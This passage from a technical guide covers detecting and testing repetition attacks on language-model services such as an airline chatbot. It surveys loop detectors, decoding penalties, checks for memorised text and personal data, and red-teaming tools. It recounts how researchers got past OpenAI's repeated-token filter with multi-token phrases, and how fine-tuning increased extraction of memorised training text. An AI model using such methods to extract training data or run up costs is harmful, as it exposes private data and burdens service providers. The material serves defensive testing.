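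The developers also noticed that loops tended to start after a mistake, so they replaced random tokens in the training text with wrong ones to teach the model to recover. Failed conversions of unfamiliar documents fell by 32%. The problem persists, and *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on newer document readers, devotes a section to it.

A simpler way to tolerate small changes is to measure how many new tokens a reply contains. The detector in *EMO* (2026) starts once a reply exceeds 4,000 tokens. It stops the model if the rate of new tokens in each of the last three 200-token windows is less than a tenth of the rate in a 400-token baseline. On a calibration set it caught 97% of loops and stopped no normal replies, though these results are probably better than they would be on new replies. It also made a mathematics test run about 12 times as fast. The detector would never start in a chatbot that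 caps replies at 1,000 tokens.

### Penalties during generation

A decoding penalty is meant to prevent loops by lowering the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text. The traditional versions act on single tokens. A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already occurred, and a frequency penalty lowers it further with each occurrence. Both also penalise spaces, full stops and common words. With a frequency penalty of 0.3, the reasoning model QwQ-32B repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then switched to repeating another.

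Ginart and colleagues' LZ penalty discourages repeated sequences of tokens. At each step it takes the last 32 tokens and searches the 512 before them for the longest match, as a compression program would. It then calculates how many bits each possible next token would add to the compressed text. A token that continues the match adds almost nothing, while one absent from the window adds about 17 bits. The method multiplies these bit counts by 0.15 and adds them to the model's scores. This makes a token that continues a loop up to about 15 times less likely relative to a new token.

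The researchers tested QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-weight model on difficult science and mathematics questions. The LZ penalty eliminated practically all loops without reducing accuracy, while the repetition penalty still left loops in up to about 4% of replies at low temperatures, which make the model favour its most likely tokens. The LZ penalty slowed generation by at most 0.55%. The researchers expect it to do worse when a user asks for repetition, such as the letter "a" a hundred times.

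DRY, a similar penalty, is available in llama.cpp and other popular programs for running open models. It penalises only tokens that would continue a sequence that has already occurred, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, found that DRY reduced the share of tokens that continued an earlier sequence of at least four tokens by 47%. Forbidding repeated sequences altogether reduced this share further, but on Llama-3-70B it also lowered accuracy on two standard tests by more than ten percentage points.

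Penalties sometimes fail because of another common setting. With top-p sampling at 0.9, the program keeps only the likeliest tokens that together reach a probability of 90% and chooses among those. If the next token of a loop has a probability of 90% or more, it is the only candidate left. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call this a lock. A penalty that can never exceed D only raises the probability q at which the lock occurs:

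q ÷ (1 − q) ≥ e^D × p ÷ (1 − p)

For p = 0.9 and D = 2, a loop locks once each of its tokens has a probability above 98.5%. Ginart and colleagues used p = 0.95 and a penalty that corresponds to a D of about 2.7. If the top-p step comes after the penalty, a loop could still lock once each of its tokens has a probability above roughly 99.6%. Their good results suggest that the LZ penalty mostly interrupts loops before their tokens become that likely.

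DRY has a related weakness in structured text. To protect formatting, it ends a match at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, so the penalty stays small where these are frequent. Chen and Wang tested DRY on loops that had already locked, using eleven models. It left 61% of the loops locked when the longest stretch without such a character was six tokens, but only 0.2% when it was eight. The airline's model proposes booking changes in JSON records, which have many such short stretches. Checking the records against a schema doesn't stop the loop either, because each repeated record is valid. A limit on the number of records would at least reject the result.

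Chen and Wang add a penalty that depends on how often the same continuation has occurred, regardless of punctuation. In 1,800 structured replies from five models, the number of loops that ran to the length limit fell from 150 to none. They also found that DRY itself lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, whereas Weidmann and colleagues, who tested a much larger model, found no measurable loss. A developer who uses a small model should therefore measure the effect before relying on DRY. No penalty of this kind prevents leaks of training text or long replies that don't repeat.

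### Memorised text and personal data

Nasr and colleagues searched a web corpus for memorised text using a 45-terabyte index, and the whole evaluation took three weeks on a machine with 176 processor cores. Most applications can't search on that scale, but a company can easily index the text it most needs to protect, such as the internal documents on which it trained its own model, and block any reply that shares 50 consecutive tokens with that text. Nasr and colleagues also required matches to be varied enough to exclude repeated spaces and lists of numbers.

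The paper also tested a method that needs less computation and no corpus. It divides the perplexity of a passage by its compressed size. Memorised text and repeated words both have low perplexity, but a compression program shrinks a repeated word to almost nothing and an ordinary paragraph only by about half.

| Passage of 1,000 characters | Perplexity | Compressed size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
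| Memorised paragraph | 1.2 | 550 bytes | 0.002 |
| Newly invented paragraph | 6 | 550 bytes | 0.011 |
| One word repeated | 1.01 | 20 bytes | 0.05 |

The memorised paragraph has the lowest ratio of perplexity to compressed size because the model predicts it almost perfectly even though the text is not simple. Nasr and colleagues found that a low ratio identified memorised text in ChatGPT's output with high precision. The ratio should only be compared between passages of similar length, because compressed size grows with length and perplexity does not.

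The method doesn't distinguish harmless memorised passages from sensitive ones, since a Bible verse and a private letter may have the same ratio. It would also flag the airline's chatbot for quoting the baggage policy, because a model can easily predict text that it is copying from its prompt. The program should therefore ignore passages that also occur in the prompt. The check also misses short secrets such as phone numbers, which are only a few tokens long.

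Personal data needs a separate search. Nasr and colleagues used regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters, to find phone numbers, e-mail addresses and postal addresses. They also used a language model to find irregular forms such as "sam AT gmail DOT com". Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8% contained data that also appeared in the web corpus. An airline's replies often include the customer's own e-mail address, so the airline's check should flag only details that are in neither the prompt nor the customer's booking. The check may still miss a name or a medical detail that has no recognisable format.

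### Text that has already reached the user

Many chatbots stream their replies, showing each word as soon as the model produces it. By the time a check finds 50 memorised tokens, the customer may already have seen the first 49. The application can remove the message from the screen, but it can't delete a screenshot or a copy saved by a program that recorded the stream.

Holding back the newest 50 tokens solves this for exact matches, because the check can finish before any of them appear. At GPT-4's speed in the Dropbox test, this would delay the start of a reply by nearly three seconds, and the text would then appear at the normal pace. A faster model would shorten the wait. The perplexity ratio needs longer passages and therefore a longer delay, so it suits replies that the application shows only when complete.

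Streaming does little harm when the output loops. The customer sees some repeated lines, which the application can remove. It should also remove them from the stored conversation, or they will become part of the next prompt. Actions such as cancelling a booking need more caution because they are harder to undo. An agent should carry out an action only after the model has finished writing it and the program has validated it.

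### Signals from the service

Measurements of the service can reveal problems that no check of a single text detects. Each of them also has innocent causes.

| Signal | Problem it can reveal | Innocent causes | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | Repetitive prompts that overload a few experts | Long prompts, busy hours | Anyone |
| Output tokens per token of user text | Requests for endless output | Short questions with long answers | Anyone |
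| Load on the busiest GPU compared with the average | Repetitive prompts that overload a few experts | Many similar documents at once | The model's operator |
| Cost per account | Runaway replies, floods of requests | A new nightly job | Anyone |

Time to first token is meaningful only when compared with that of prompts of similar length. Even then, a company that rents its model can't tell whether its own prompts or another customer's caused a delay. An operator can check the load on each GPU. If one GPU is far busier than the others while the total number of tokens is normal, the traffic is probably concentrated on a few experts, and repetitive prompts are one possible cause.

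The ratio of output to input should count only the user's own text as input. The "poem secret" request produced more than 1,300 output tokens for each of its eight input tokens. If the airline's template and policy had added 4,600 tokens to the prompt and the program had counted them, the ratio would have been 2.3, which looks harmless. Ordinary requests can also have a high ratio. A customer who asks for a packing list in six words may get 400 tokens in reply, so the program should check the ratio only when the output reaches a minimum length.

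Cost per account is the slowest signal but the hardest to evade with clever wording, since it depends only on what the account uses. It misses an attacker who spreads requests over many accounts. A spending limit can also fail if the program charges each request only when it ends. For example, an account with 10,000 tokens left could start 100 requests at once, and each would pass the check. With a cap of 1,000 tokens per reply, those requests could use 100,000 tokens in total. The program can prevent this by reserving the full cap when a request starts and returning the unused part afterwards.

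## Testing a detector, and how repetition filters have failed

A detector can pass all its developers' tests and still miss a new attack, especially if the developers built and tested it with the same published prompts. OpenAI's filter for repetitive prompts failed in this way, and this seems to be the only such failure with a detailed public record.

### OpenAI's filter, 2023 to 2024

Nasr and colleagues began discussing their extraction attack with the affected companies on 30 August 2023 and published it on 28 November. By around then, OpenAI was refusing prompts that repeated a single token many times. ChatGPT also began flagging requests to repeat a word forever as violations of its terms, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*.

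In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood looked for gaps in OpenAI's filtering of repetitive prompts. On 4 January, OpenAI's developer interface rejected a prompt that repeated a single-token word. On 8 January it accepted 2,048 copies of a two-token phrase, and GPT-3.5 diverged. The next day GPT-4 diverged after 12,000 copies of a different phrase. Dropbox reported both results on 24 January, and by 29 January OpenAI was blocking repeated phrases too.

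The first filter covered little beyond what the extraction paper had shown. The paper reported that only single-token words made GPT-3.5 diverge, and Breitenbach and Wood say that the filter reflected this emphasis. Testing such a filter with the paper's own prompts would have shown a detection rate of 100%. But the paper's explanation of why those prompts worked was speculative, so it gave OpenAI little reason to assume that phrases were safe.

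The extended filter may also have covered only short phrases. In *Repetitive prompt error 400*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the interface rejected 201 copies of a greeting of two or three tokens but accepted 1,000 copies of a five-token greeting. This gap may have been harmless, since GPT-3.5 replied sensibly to the longer greeting and remarked on how often the user had repeated it, but one reply to one phrase doesn't show that all five-token phrases were safe.

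The filter also blocked ordinary work. In *Error Code 400 for Repetitive Prompt Patterns*, another thread on the forum, one developer traced the error to a word repeated many times in a row in a document, and another to a pattern of line breaks and full stops. A third had split about 100,000 inputs into ten files, and two of the files failed. If one refused input was enough to stop a file, the filter may have rejected as few as two inputs, so the failure rate per input could have been far below 20%. One participant called the error message misleading because it described a problem with the prompt when the fault was in data that the application had inserted.

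### Exploits and vulnerabilities

The researchers who announced the repeated-word attack distinguished a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system, from an exploit, which is a particular way of taking advantage of that flaw. Their prompt was the exploit. The vulnerabilities were that ChatGPT had memorised a good deal of its training text and that a prompt could make it diverge. A filter for repeated words blocks the exploit but leaves both vulnerabilities in place. They compared it to a firewall that blocks any web request containing the SQL command for deleting a table, while the program behind it still pastes users' text into its queries.

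A second attack in the same study supports their argument because it needs no repetition. OpenAI lets developers fine-tune some of its models, which means training them further on the developers' own examples. Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 memorised passages that the repeated-word attack had extracted, then prompted it with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia. The share of its output that belonged to memorised passages rose from 0.08% to 16.9%, and these were not the passages used for fine-tuning. For GPT-4, the share rose from 0.6% to 11.4%. The experiments cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4.

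When they fine-tuned the models on 1,000 ordinary documents from a public collection instead, the shares were 4.3% and 4.8%. The first attack had therefore produced material that made the second more effective, and a filter added later could not recover that material. The airline's customers can't fine-tune its model, so this attack is a problem for the model's developer, not the airline. But it shows that the memorised text could still be extracted.

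Filters are still useful. A filter may take days to deploy, while retraining a large model can take months, and the filter makes attacks harder in the meantime. After OpenAI blocked repeated single tokens, an attacker had to find a phrase that worked. Dropbox's engineers found their first such phrase by chance and used a script to look for others. The GPT-4 phrase needed 24,000 tokens per prompt and did not always produce the Bible passage.

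It is harder to say how much time the first filter gained. Dropbox found the gap during a routine security review about six weeks after the paper appeared, but an attacker who found it sooner would have had no reason to announce it. A few weeks of protection are still worth having if the filter takes little effort to build and run and its false alarms are tolerable. However, a team may treat the problem as solved once the published prompt stops working. To avoid this, it can record the exploit and the vulnerability as separate issues and close only the exploit issue when it installs the filter.

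### Building the test prompts

A test set should cover more kinds of repetition than the published attacks do. The table lists five things to vary, with values the airline might use.

| What to vary | Possible values | A fault this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat unit | 1, 2, 3, 5, 13, 40 and 300 tokens | The check finds only short units |
| Number of copies | 30, 125, 500, 2,000 and 8,000 | The cut-off is higher than the number that disturbs the model |
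| Position | Before the question, after it, or inside a long document | The check reads only the start, or a long text dilutes the score |
| Language | English, Spanish, Arabic and Japanese | The check expects spaces between words |
| Surrounding text | None, ordinary prose, or a fare table | The check relaxes its limit for text that looks like a table |

These values give 1,260 combinations, minus those that exceed the length cap, and a program can generate them all. The program should choose the repeat units at random from the tokenizer's vocabulary, because a developer who picks them by hand will tend to use words from published attacks. If a fifth of the test prompts repeated a single token and the rest repeated longer units, OpenAI's first filter would have caught about 20% of the prompts.

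When units are built from token numbers, the program should also convert each finished prompt to text and back to tokens, and confirm that it still contains the intended unit and number of copies. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for testing models' resistance to attacks, notes that hosted models accept only text. When the provider's tokenizer splits that text again, neighbouring tokens may merge, including where the test text meets the template. Better handling of such details raised the success rate of identical attacks by up to 28% on some models.

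The detector can quickly score the whole set without sending anything to the model. This shows whether it finds repetition, but not whether it finds the repetition that disrupts the model's replies. To learn that, the team has to send prompts to the model. Ten replies to each of 1,260 prompts would take 12,600 requests, so it is reasonable to start with a sample and concentrate on prompts that the detector passed. A miss is a prompt that the detector passes but that disrupts the replies, and a false positive is one that it flags but that has no effect.

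Each repetitive prompt should have a control of the same length with varied text. Without one, the team can't tell whether the model overlooked a question because of the repetition or the prompt's length. Replies also vary, so ten normal replies in a row show with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 26%.

The team needs a simple rule for each kind of failure. For lost instructions, it can ask two questions and check whether the reply answers both, as Dropbox's engineers did. For delays, it can compare the time to first token with the control's. Leaks are harder to score because the result depends on how memorised text is defined. In Dropbox's GPT-3.5 example, the longest stretch that matched a public web page was 43 tokens. Breitenbach and Wood counted the reply as memorised text because several matching stretches occurred together, but none alone would meet Nasr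 and colleagues' threshold of 50 tokens.

The program should also record a refusal by the provider as a separate outcome, because a refusal doesn't show how the model would have responded, and the provider's filter may change without notice. Since OpenAI has treated some of these requests as violations of its terms, a team should check its provider's rules before sending thousands of them.

### Testing against someone who knows the detector

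A fixed set of prompts tests how a detector handles attacks that its developers thought of. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) calls this a static evaluation. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. The paper studies a different problem, whether a tokenizer's vocabulary reveals what data its developers used, but its results show how much the type of evaluation can matter. One defence reduced an unchanged attack's AUC to 0.548, close to guessing, but attackers who adapted to the defence raised it to 0.694.

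A simple adaptive test for a repetition detector is to give a colleague the source code, the cut-offs and an afternoon to get a run of repeated text past it. The colleague might insert a different word just before each count reaches its limit, repeat a unit longer than the largest lag the match rate covers, or split the run between two form fields. Any input that gets through should go into the permanent test set. The set should also include some inputs that disturb a model without repeating exactly, which *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* describes as an easy way around simple filters. The detector will probably miss most of these, and the test report should include that result.

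### Harmless files and separate error rates

Much of the work in testing a detector is collecting harmless repetitive documents. The airline could use payment logs, fare tables, empty spreadsheets, badly converted PDFs and transcripts of poor recordings. It should add conversations in which the model wrote something repetitive, since *Issue with Error 400 "Repetitive Patterns" Triggered by Message History* describes how these can lock a user out. The team should test every document inside the complete prompt, because the insurance question that Yadav described would probably have passed on its own.

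A results table should list the detection rate and the false positive rate in separate columns, because detectors with the same accuracy can differ greatly in both. On a test set of 200 harmful prompts and 800 harmless ones, a detector that flags nothing is 80% accurate, and so is one that flags every harmful prompt along with 200 harmless ones.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Accuracy |
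|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 8 of 800 (1%) | 89.2% |
| B | 190 of 200 (95%) | 98 of 800 (12.25%) | 89.2% |

Detectors A and B each make 108 mistakes. On 10,000 harmless questions a day, A would raise about 100 false alarms and B about 1,225, if those questions resembled the test set. The report should also break down the detection rate and the false positive rate by type of prompt. A detector with an overall detection rate of 95% could still miss every prompt that repeats a 300-token unit, and one with an overall false positive rate of 1% could still flag every payment log.

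The team should repeat the whole test, including the requests to the model, whenever the model changes. Storing each artificial prompt as a unit length, a number of copies and a random seed helps because the program can then build an equivalent prompt for a new tokenizer, which might split stored text differently.

### What garak and Promptfoo test

Two free tools include ready-made repetition tests. Both test how a model or application responds, so neither measures a detector's false positive rate.

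garak has three relevant tests, which it calls probes. Repeat asks the model to keep repeating one of four common words, with varying numbers of copies already in the prompt. RepeatExtended does the same with about a hundred words and symbols, but it is off by default. RepeatedToken is based on Dropbox's research. By default it runs three tests, each of which asks the model to repeat a string of two tokens forever and includes 1,024 copies of it.

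These defaults leave large gaps. The 1,024 copies are half as many as in Dropbox's GPT-3.5 example and less than a tenth as many as in its GPT-4 example. RepeatedToken also selects its strings with cl100k_base, so the unit may not be two tokens long in a model with another tokenizer. A developer can change the number of copies, the tokenizer and the unit length in RepeatedToken's settings. The Repeat probe limits replies to 1,024 tokens, so it would miss a model that diverges later. None of the probes puts a question after the repeated text to see whether the model still answers it.

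The probes also score replies in nearly opposite ways. garak's detector for Repeat passes a reply that contains only the repeated word, while its detector for RepeatedToken fails long or repetitive replies. A model that repeats a phrase for pages as instructed would therefore pass Repeat and fail RepeatedToken.

This may explain some odd results in AVID, a public database of AI failures. Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, passed only 54 of 256 attempts on RepeatedToken (AVID, 2026) but all 36 on Repeat. Another detector, which looks for signs of refusal, found none in those 36 replies, so the model was probably following instructions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b passed 254 of 256 attempts on RepeatedToken and all 36 on Repeat, but AVID lists signs of refusal in 32 of its Repeat replies.

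AVID describes RepeatedToken as a test of whether a model leaks data, but the detector never compares a reply with any training text. Kimi's 202 failures therefore show only that it gave long or repetitive replies, which cost money but may contain nothing secret.

Promptfoo's *Divergent Repetition Plugin* covers a different kind of prompt. Its four examples are short requests to write a word endlessly, and three of them contain that word only once. A repetition counter should let all four through, so the plugin tests the application's output rather than its input check. It assesses whether the reply contains copied training data or sensitive information and whether the application limits the reply's length. Promptfoo doesn't explain how its grader would recognise training data that only the model's developer can see.

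Either tool can quickly show that an application has no protection. A pass is much weaker evidence that the application is protected, particularly when the main concern is a repetitive document placed before a real question.

### RareTrap

The tests so far start with a kind of prompt that someone already suspects of causing problems. In September 2026, Eshra and colleagues published RareTrap, which looks for runaway replies without assuming what causes them. It defines a very large population of prompts and estimates what share of them make a model write an extremely long or repetitive reply.

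RareTrap starts each prompt with a list z of 200 random numbers from a normal distribution. It then uses a small open model, called the surrogate, in which every token has an embedding. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, it calculates a point among those embeddings:

e = μ + C^½ · Q · R · z

Here μ is the average embedding, and C describes how the embeddings spread around it. Q is a fixed random matrix that expands 200 numbers to the length of an embedding. R is a fixed rotation, different for each position, so the same z gives a different point at each one. RareTrap chooses the token nearest to each point, joins the 40 tokens into a text and sends it to the model under test. Because z has a known distribution and every other step is fixed, each possible prompt has a definite probability.

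Severe failures may be rare. If one prompt in 3,000 causes a failure, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain none. RareTrap therefore works in stages. It sends 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest replies. It then makes many small random changes to the numbers behind those 100 prompts, rejecting any change that shortens the reply below the stage's threshold. The acceptance rule ensures that the new prompts follow the original distribution, restricted to prompts whose replies meet the threshold. After generating 900 new prompts, RareTrap again keeps the 100 with the longest replies and raises the threshold.

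Each completed stage stands for a tenth of the population before it. If n of the 1,000 prompts in the last of m sets reach the target, the estimated probability is

p = 0.1^(m − 1) × n ÷ 1,000

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, for example, the threshold rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the fourth set, about 335 of the 1,000 replies reached the target of 20,000 tokens, which gives an estimate of 0.001 × 0.335, or 0.0335%. The estimate took 3,700 requests. When at least 20 of the first 200 prompts reach the target, RareTrap skips the stages and reports the share that reached it.

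### Results for open and commercial models

Eshra and colleagues measured two failures in ten open-weight models: replies of at least 20,000 tokens, and replies with a repetition score r of at least 0.99. They gave every model prompts made with the surrogate Qwen3-0.6B. They made a second population of prompts with the tested model's own embeddings for the first eight models in the table, and with Qwen2.5-0.5B for the last two.

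| Model | Very long replies, Qwen3-0.6B prompts | Very long replies, second population | Repetitive replies, Qwen3-0.6B prompts | Repetitive replies, second population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 99.5% | 44.5% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 35% | 22.5% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 1.9% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% | 6.4% | 48.5% |
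| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.39% | 2.3% | 0.73% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.93% | 54.5% | 1.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.33% | 0.61% | 0.04% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 0.09% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 0.67% | 5.7% | 0.61% |

The models differ greatly even on the same prompts. GPT-OSS-20B passed nearly all of garak's tests in AVID, yet almost a third of the prompts made from its own embeddings led to a reply of 20,000 tokens. The two evaluations use different prompts and different definitions of failure, so a model can pass one and fail the other.

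Eshra and colleagues tested two commercial models only for long replies. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, reached the 20,000-token limit on an estimated 1.3% of the prompts. In nearly all of these cases, hidden reasoning used all the tokens, so the user would have received no text. A test program that checks only the visible reply might record a harmless empty answer, so it should also log the number of output tokens.

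For Claude Sonnet 4.6, an estimated 0.034% of random prompts caused runaway replies at high effort and 0.023% at medium effort, though the medium-effort run counted any reply of at least 6,000 tokens as a runaway. A safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts. If it blocked the same share in the high-effort run, about one in 800 of the prompts that got through would have caused a runaway reply.

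Most of the long replies kept going when the length limit was raised. For DeepSeek's model, 16% of the Qwen3-0.6B prompts led to at least 20,000 tokens and 11.5% to at least 100,000. Many models wrote that the prompt was unreadable and that they should ask for clarification, then carried on writing. Two replies would be useful test cases for a loop detector. One repeated the same sentence pattern with more than 370 different subjects, which makes the loop hard to catch. In the other, GPT-OSS-20B crossed the repetition threshold after 636 tokens but recovered and wrote a polite request for clarification, so stopping it early would have lost a good answer.

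### Why these are not deployment rates

No real service receives prompts drawn from RareTrap's distribution. Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often failures occur in use. The airline can't conclude from them that 1.3% of its customers' questions would cause a runaway reply in GPT-5.4.

The figures also depend heavily on how researchers define the population. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, changing the surrogate raised the estimate for long replies from 0.93% to 54.5%. Doubling the number of positions from 40 to 80 raised one estimate for Qwen3-14B from 0.04% to 1.2%. Comparisons between models are meaningful only if the surrogate and the other settings stay the same.

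The method seems sound for moderately rare failures. In the four cases where the researchers compared it with ordinary random sampling, its average estimate fell within the sampling method's 95% confidence interval. They did not check much smaller probabilities this way, and they limit their accuracy claims accordingly. The estimates for Claude are among the smallest in the study. The commercial models also chose their tokens partly at random, so their figures reflect both the effect of the prompt and chance variation between replies.

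### Prompts without repetition

RareTrap's prompts do not appear to have been repetitive. The paper describes them as short strings that mix several scripts and contain no clear request. It gives no repetition scores, and some prompts may have contained a token several times. But with only 40 positions, even a single token filling the whole prompt would have appeared 40 times, about a third of the smallest number of repeats that disturbed GPT-3.5 in Dropbox's tests.

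An input check for long runs would therefore have passed these prompts, which is correct by its own definition because the repetition arose in the reply. A detector's test report should not count such prompts towards its detection rate for repetitive input, but it should list them as a known cause of runaway replies that the detector doesn't address.

Other input checks might stop many of them. Text that jumps between scripts usually has very high perplexity, so a perplexity limit might catch it. The airline could also question any message that mixes, say, five writing systems. Neither check would help against a runaway reply to an ordinary sentence, and RareTrap's experiments do not show how common such replies are. The airline's cap of 1,000 output tokens would apply in every case, provided it also counts hidden reasoning.
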